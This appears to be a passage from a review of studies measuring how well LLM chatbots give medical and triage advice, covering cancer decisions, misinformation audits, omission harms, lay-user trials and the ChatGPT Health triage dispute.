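GPT-4o, by far the oldest of the four models, looked best after one run but was well behind Gemini 3 Pro after four. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained more than ten points over those runs. GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-4o on average, so newer models don't always agree more with specialists. All four models were better at identifying patients for chemotherapy than for surgery. The decision to operate often depends on scans and on how fit the patient is, which a written summary may not fully convey.

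One possible remedy is to give the model the guidelines. Systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) search a collection of documents and base the answer on the passages they find, so the model doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. In *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making*, Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5, supplied with guidelines, agreed with the tumor board more often than MedGemma, a Google model specialised in medicine, did without them. The result is encouraging for retrieval, but the two models differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't show how much the guidelines contributed.

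Variation between runs can be useful, because a recommendation that keeps changing is probably less reliable. *CancerGUIDE* (2025) describes a system that recommends a path through the NCCN guidelines for patients with non-small cell lung cancer. A second program uses the consistency of the models' answers, together with some expert annotations, to estimate how likely each recommendation is to be right. Given one correct and one incorrect recommendation, it assigns the higher confidence to the correct one about 80% of the time (an AUROC of 0.804, where 0.5 is guessing). That would help a clinician decide which recommendations to check first, but the program would still assign high confidence to many wrong ones.

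Patients' general questions are easier for chatbots than treatment decisions. *Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A* put 20 questions to each of five chatbots and scored the answers from 0 to 3 for agreement with guidelines. GPT-5.5 averaged 2.63, and Gemini had the lowest average, 1.49. No answer contradicted the guidelines outright or contained harmful advice. The weaker chatbots lost points mainly for leaving out key information, which Chen and colleagues mostly did not penalize in their study.

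### An audit with deliberately difficult questions

Tiller and colleagues found much worse results in their audit, *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026). In February 2025 they put 50 questions each to ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok. Two experts in each subject rated the 250 answers and judged 30% somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, an answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment or to harm when followed without professional guidance.

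The researchers chose questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, all subjects on which false claims are common. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) gives "Does 5G cause cancer?" and "Which supplements are best for overall health?" as examples. Some questions contained a doubtful assumption, such as one asking how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits. The researchers acknowledge that choosing questions this way may have overstated how common problematic answers are. The 19.6% is best read as a failure rate for questions like these, and it is weak evidence of how chatbots handle ordinary ones.

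Ticong (2026) reports in *Grok Had Highest Share of 'Highly Problematic' Health Answers* that 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers were responses to open-ended questions. These questions typically called for a list, which leaves more room for error. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, where official advice is plentiful, and worst on nutrition and athletic performance.

In *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope*, a *Washington Post* report, Cha also uses an incorrect denominator, describing one in five of the wrong answers as dangerous. The audit's figure is one in five of all answers, or about two in five of the problematic ones.

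The audit appeared in April 2026, but the models it tested date from 2024 or earlier. Hedrih lists Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5. OpenAI had replaced GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT with GPT-4o mini in July 2024, so it isn't clear which model gave the answers attributed to ChatGPT 3.5. CHART is meant to prevent this kind of reporting gap.

### Harm from what an answer leaves out

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured omissions and wrong actions separately, using real questions from doctors. The 2026 revision includes models as recent as GPT-5.5. Its 100 cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice. The researchers changed details to protect patients' privacy, and specialists checked that the cases still made sense.

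To build the reference standard, the team had eight LLMs propose good and bad actions for each case, then merged the duplicates. This left 4,249 actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means that the answer should include the action, so omitting it is a harm of omission. Recommending an action rated 3 or less is a harm of commission. Actions in between count as uncertain. An error counted as severe only if it involved omitting an action rated 9 or recommending one rated 1, and all three raters agreed.

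An LLM then matches each answer to the list of actions. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Because the experts had rated specific actions in advance, nobody had to judge whether a vague paragraph was good medical advice, which the oncologists had disagreed about in 2023. On the actions the experts considered clearly right or wrong, the three ratings fell within two points of each other 95.5% of the time. That is a looser test than identical scores, so it can't be compared directly with the 61.9%.

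In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of the immunotherapy drug nivolumab. She wants to continue, and her doctor asks whether she can. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and preventive medication, although it warned of a high risk of a worse reaction.

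Across 20 recent LLMs and four clinical tools that use retrieval, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The clinical tools had the lowest rates, which is the best evidence here that retrieval helps, though their makers have also tuned them for medical work in other ways. Even the worst model was safer than the researchers' hypothetical adviser who recommends nothing, which left potential for severe harm in 37% of cases.

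These rates probably overstate the danger. The grading model often counted an action as omitted when the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions involved counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. The researchers caution that the percentages are not rates of injury to real patients. The errors still matter, because each severe omission was an action that three physicians had independently given the highest possible rating.

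In the earlier cancer study, Chen and colleagues did not require a complete list of options, so an answer could be fully concordant and still lack something the patient needed. Wu and colleagues found that a prompt asking for completeness improved the overall scores of the general-purpose models they tested. These scores combine both kinds of error and weight them by severity. The same prompt made the clinical tools worse, perhaps because their developers had already written suitable instructions into them.

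Changes in wording also affected these models. Specialists approved ten variations of each case, such as an extra item of medical history, that should not have changed the advice. All the models did worse on the variations, though the clinical tools' performance fell the least.

The researchers also ran a randomised trial with 101 generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI raised their scores, but they still scored below many of the models alone. Those who consulted the chatbot exchanged fewer than two messages per case on average, and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had adopted everything GPT-5.4 recommended to them, they would have scored higher than they actually did and higher than the model, because the physicians' plans and the model's advice each included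 things the other lacked.

The scoring may have put the physicians at a disadvantage. LLMs had proposed the actions on the list, so physicians could earn no points for a sensible step that no LLM had suggested. A physician who left out a step because it seemed too obvious to write down lost as many points as one who hadn't thought of it.

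## What happens when members of the public ask the questions

In most of the studies so far, researchers asked the model the questions, and clinicians or programs judged the answers. A member of the public has to decide which symptoms to mention, understand the reply and then act on it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study of 1,298 adults in the UK, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much these steps reduce accuracy.

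Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, each about a patient at home. Some described minor problems such as a cold, and others described emergencies such as a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out what mattered. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the best course of action, which could be self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case, and their combined lists became the reference standard for conditions.

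Between August and October 2024, the researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web before answering) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, choosing a disposition and naming the conditions behind the choice. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the doctors' list, even if it also named wrong ones.

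The researchers also gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right disposition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Participants using these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies a success rate of at most about 48% for the control group. The groups were about equally good at choosing the right level of care. Across the whole study, people chose correctly 43.0% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and all groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

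On their own, the models recommended the right level of care in an average of 56.3% of cases. Even if participants had passed on every detail and followed every recommendation, they would have chosen the wrong level of care in more than four cases out of ten. The models were much better at naming conditions, so the participants' difficulties show most clearly in that task.

### Where the right answer gets lost

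GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it had the whole scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. Fewer than 34.5% of the participants' final answers named a relevant condition. About half of the drop therefore happened before the model made its suggestions, and half afterwards.

To see why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about.

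In two conversations about the subarachnoid haemorrhage, participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised that participant to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The missing detail may explain the difference, because sudden onset is typical of this kind of bleeding. The advice to lie down was still bad, since a severe headache with a stiff neck is a warning sign even without sudden onset, and the model could have asked how the headache began.

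Missing symptoms less easily explain the accuracy lost after the models made their suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Participants' final answers contained 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the list. Random picks from the models' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants were barely better than chance at telling the good suggestions from the bad. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

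The models also made mistakes that had little to do with the participants. One gave part of a US phone number and then, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. In two conversations the model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. Some participants did notice errors and redirect the conversation. But people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes, even though their answers were no better, which suggests that user satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a chatbot has helped.

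### Exams and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues checked whether models' scores on medical exam questions would have predicted these results. They picked 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions and compared each model's score with the performance of the people using it. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

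Simulated patients were also a poor guide to how real people would perform. The team had GPT-4o play the participant, with instructions to use everyday language and keep its messages short. These simulated participants named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results on conditions had no relationship to those of the human participants. They were unnaturally consistent, with all ten attempts at the disposition right or all ten wrong in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. MAI-DxO's scores also come from simulated consultations, so they may not show how it would perform with real patients.

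### Limits of the study, and newer trials

The participants weren't ill but were paid £2.25 to act out a written scenario, and it is unclear which way this biases the results. A real patient can feel where the pain is and has more reason to keep asking, but may be frightened and doesn't start with a description of the symptoms written by doctors. The ten scenarios mostly covered common conditions, which people may recognise without help, so a chatbot might be more useful for rare ones.

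The models' age is a bigger problem for readers now. All three were from 2024 or earlier, and *Nature Medicine* published the results in February 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people using them would also do better.

Two trials could help show what happens when members of the public ask the questions. Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China ran one with 6,360 participants, which finished in July 2025, according to AI Analytics' *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. Participants used either the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine, and the researchers planned to compare participants' answers with their first guesses and with the answers DeepSeek gave on its own. Lahore University of Management Sciences is sponsoring the other, which is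 recruiting. It compares an ordinary chatbot with a structured one designed to deal with incomplete descriptions of symptoms and misunderstood advice, according to Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*.

### ChatGPT Health and missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Physicians gave feedback on its answers more than 600,000 times during two years of development, according to Advisory Board (2026). Two days after the launch, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) began testing how well it performed triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Their paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, covers the model's advice but not how people interpret it, because no members of the public took part.

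The team wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each in two versions: one with only symptoms and history, and one that added measurements such as blood tests. It then varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether something such as cost made it hard to get care. These factors had 16 combinations, which gave 960 prompts across the 60 versions. Three physicians set the reference standard on a four-level scale: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. For half of the versions, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

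In cases where only one level of urgency was correct, ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the scale. It was right in 93.0% of responses for patients who should see a doctor within weeks and 76.9% for those who should see one within 24 to 48 hours. For patients who could safely stay at home, it was right only 35.2% of the time, though it never sent any of them to the emergency department. The main finding was that it under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, advising patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when they needed more urgent care.

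That percentage represents 33 errors in 64 responses to two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplement shows that the other five were all in the version of the diabetes case that included laboratory results. In some of those five, ChatGPT Health correctly identified early or mild ketoacidosis but didn't treat it as an emergency.

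The team later tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Across all six scenarios, it under-triaged the patient in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. Neither 17% nor 51.6% is an estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general, because the researchers chose the scenarios rather than sampling them from real patients. The evidence is also weaker than the number of responses suggests because, as an anonymous reviewer pointed out in the published peer review file, repeating a case with variations that barely affect the answer adds little to the test.

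### The dispute over the answer format

The prompt ended with instructions to give an explanation, one letter from A to D and a confidence score. The model had to base its answer only on the message and choose a letter even if it would normally ask clarifying questions. People at home don't write like this. In March 2026 David Fraile Navarro, Farah Magrabi and Enrico Coiera argued that the format, rather than the models' ability, caused the failures.

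One study used 17 scenarios that its researchers generated with LLMs under a physician's direction. Five models scored 6.4 percentage points higher when the message resembled a patient's and the model could answer freely. Three of the models chose the multiple-choice letter for the emergency department at most 24% of the time in cases where they recommended going there in their own words.

This partial replication couldn't identify what caused the improvement, because the researchers changed the instructions and the answer format together and left measurements out of the patient-style messages. They also used their own cases and tested the models directly instead of using ChatGPT Health. The replication did show that a model's score can depend on how it has to answer.

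In October, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) reversed the result with a better experiment, published in a revised version of the paper, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The revision added the word "only" to the title. The researchers gave six recent models Ramaswamy and colleagues' 60 descriptions, either in the original wording or rewritten in a patient's language, and asked for either a letter or free text. Two LLMs converted the free-text answers to the four-level scale. The last column covers the four asthma and ketoacidosis descriptions behind the original 51.6%.

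| Wording | Answer | Overall accuracy | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Performance was worst with the most natural combination, a question in a patient's wording and a free-form answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues now say their earlier claim that natural interaction restores performance doesn't hold in general.

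The free-text answers were less alarming than the 50.0% suggests. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis and no test results, the models typically said that it looked like ketoacidosis. They told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, see somebody today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or there was no way to check. The LLM judges had to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they often recorded this as seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. When the models had to answer the same message by choosing a lettered option, they chose the emergency department in all 12 runs. This doesn't prove that the advice was the same in both formats, since the models produced each answer separately.

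A peer reviewer had already raised this objection with Ramaswamy and colleagues, saying that the prompts were unlike anything a patient would write and suggesting that the model be allowed to answer freely. The team replied that it had tested no other prompts, had chosen fixed answers to make the results reproducible, and would list the format as a limitation. It also argued that the model was unlikely to do better in real use, because the test descriptions were clear and complete. Bean and colleagues' findings support that argument where people leave out symptoms. The argument is weaker where a model could have asked about those symptoms, and 37% of the free-text answers in the October experiment included a question to the patient.

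The two teams also disagree about how urgent the asthma case was. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used an inhaler four times with only partial relief, but could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues say no experienced clinician would delay such a case, but the physician who checked answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't agree that it had to go to the emergency department. The measurements support the original emergency label, at least for the version that included them. They show a slightly raised level of carbon dioxide, which suggests that the patient is tiring, because people struggling to breathe usually breathe out more carbon dioxide than normal. Given those measurements and the original prompt, the six newer models chose the emergency department in all 12 runs. Without the measurements, they did so in only four.

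None of this settles how safe ChatGPT Health was. The October experiment used other models and only one of the 16 variations of each description, the one with no mention of barriers or reassurance. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four emergencies on that variation, but four answers are too few to distinguish a failure rate of 17% from one of 50%. The experiment does show that the 51.6% figure shouldn't be read as a general property of chatbots. It did not test what happens when the patient replies to the model's questions.

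*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested newer models on respiratory questions, again without members of the public, and found lower rates of under-triage. ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 4.7% of its 150 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. On high-risk questions, the rates rose to 8%, 16% and 22%. Models in 2026 therefore still understate urgency, but how often depends heavily on the model and the cases.

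### Details that shouldn't change the advice

Patients often pass on other people's opinions, which can be wrong. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the effect of adding a remark from friends or family that played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, where two levels of urgency were acceptable, 13.3% of responses departed from the model's usual recommendation with the remark, compared with 3.3% without it (reported odds ratio 11.7). Of the 32 changed recommendations, 30 were still within the acceptable range. In cases that clearly needed care within two days or sooner, the remark did not significantly affect under-triage.

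Race and sex had no significant effect either, but the study was too small to rule one out. Its results are compatible with an under-triage rate for Black patients from about 8 percentage points lower to 14 percentage points higher than for white patients.

More worryingly, irrelevant test results could stop ChatGPT Health from displaying its banner linking to a suicide and crisis helpline. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none when the researchers added normal blood test results. They then tried five more scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. With this patient's and one other from the original set, that made seven scenarios, each described with and without test results. For ten of these 14 descriptions, the banner appeared in none of the 160 responses.
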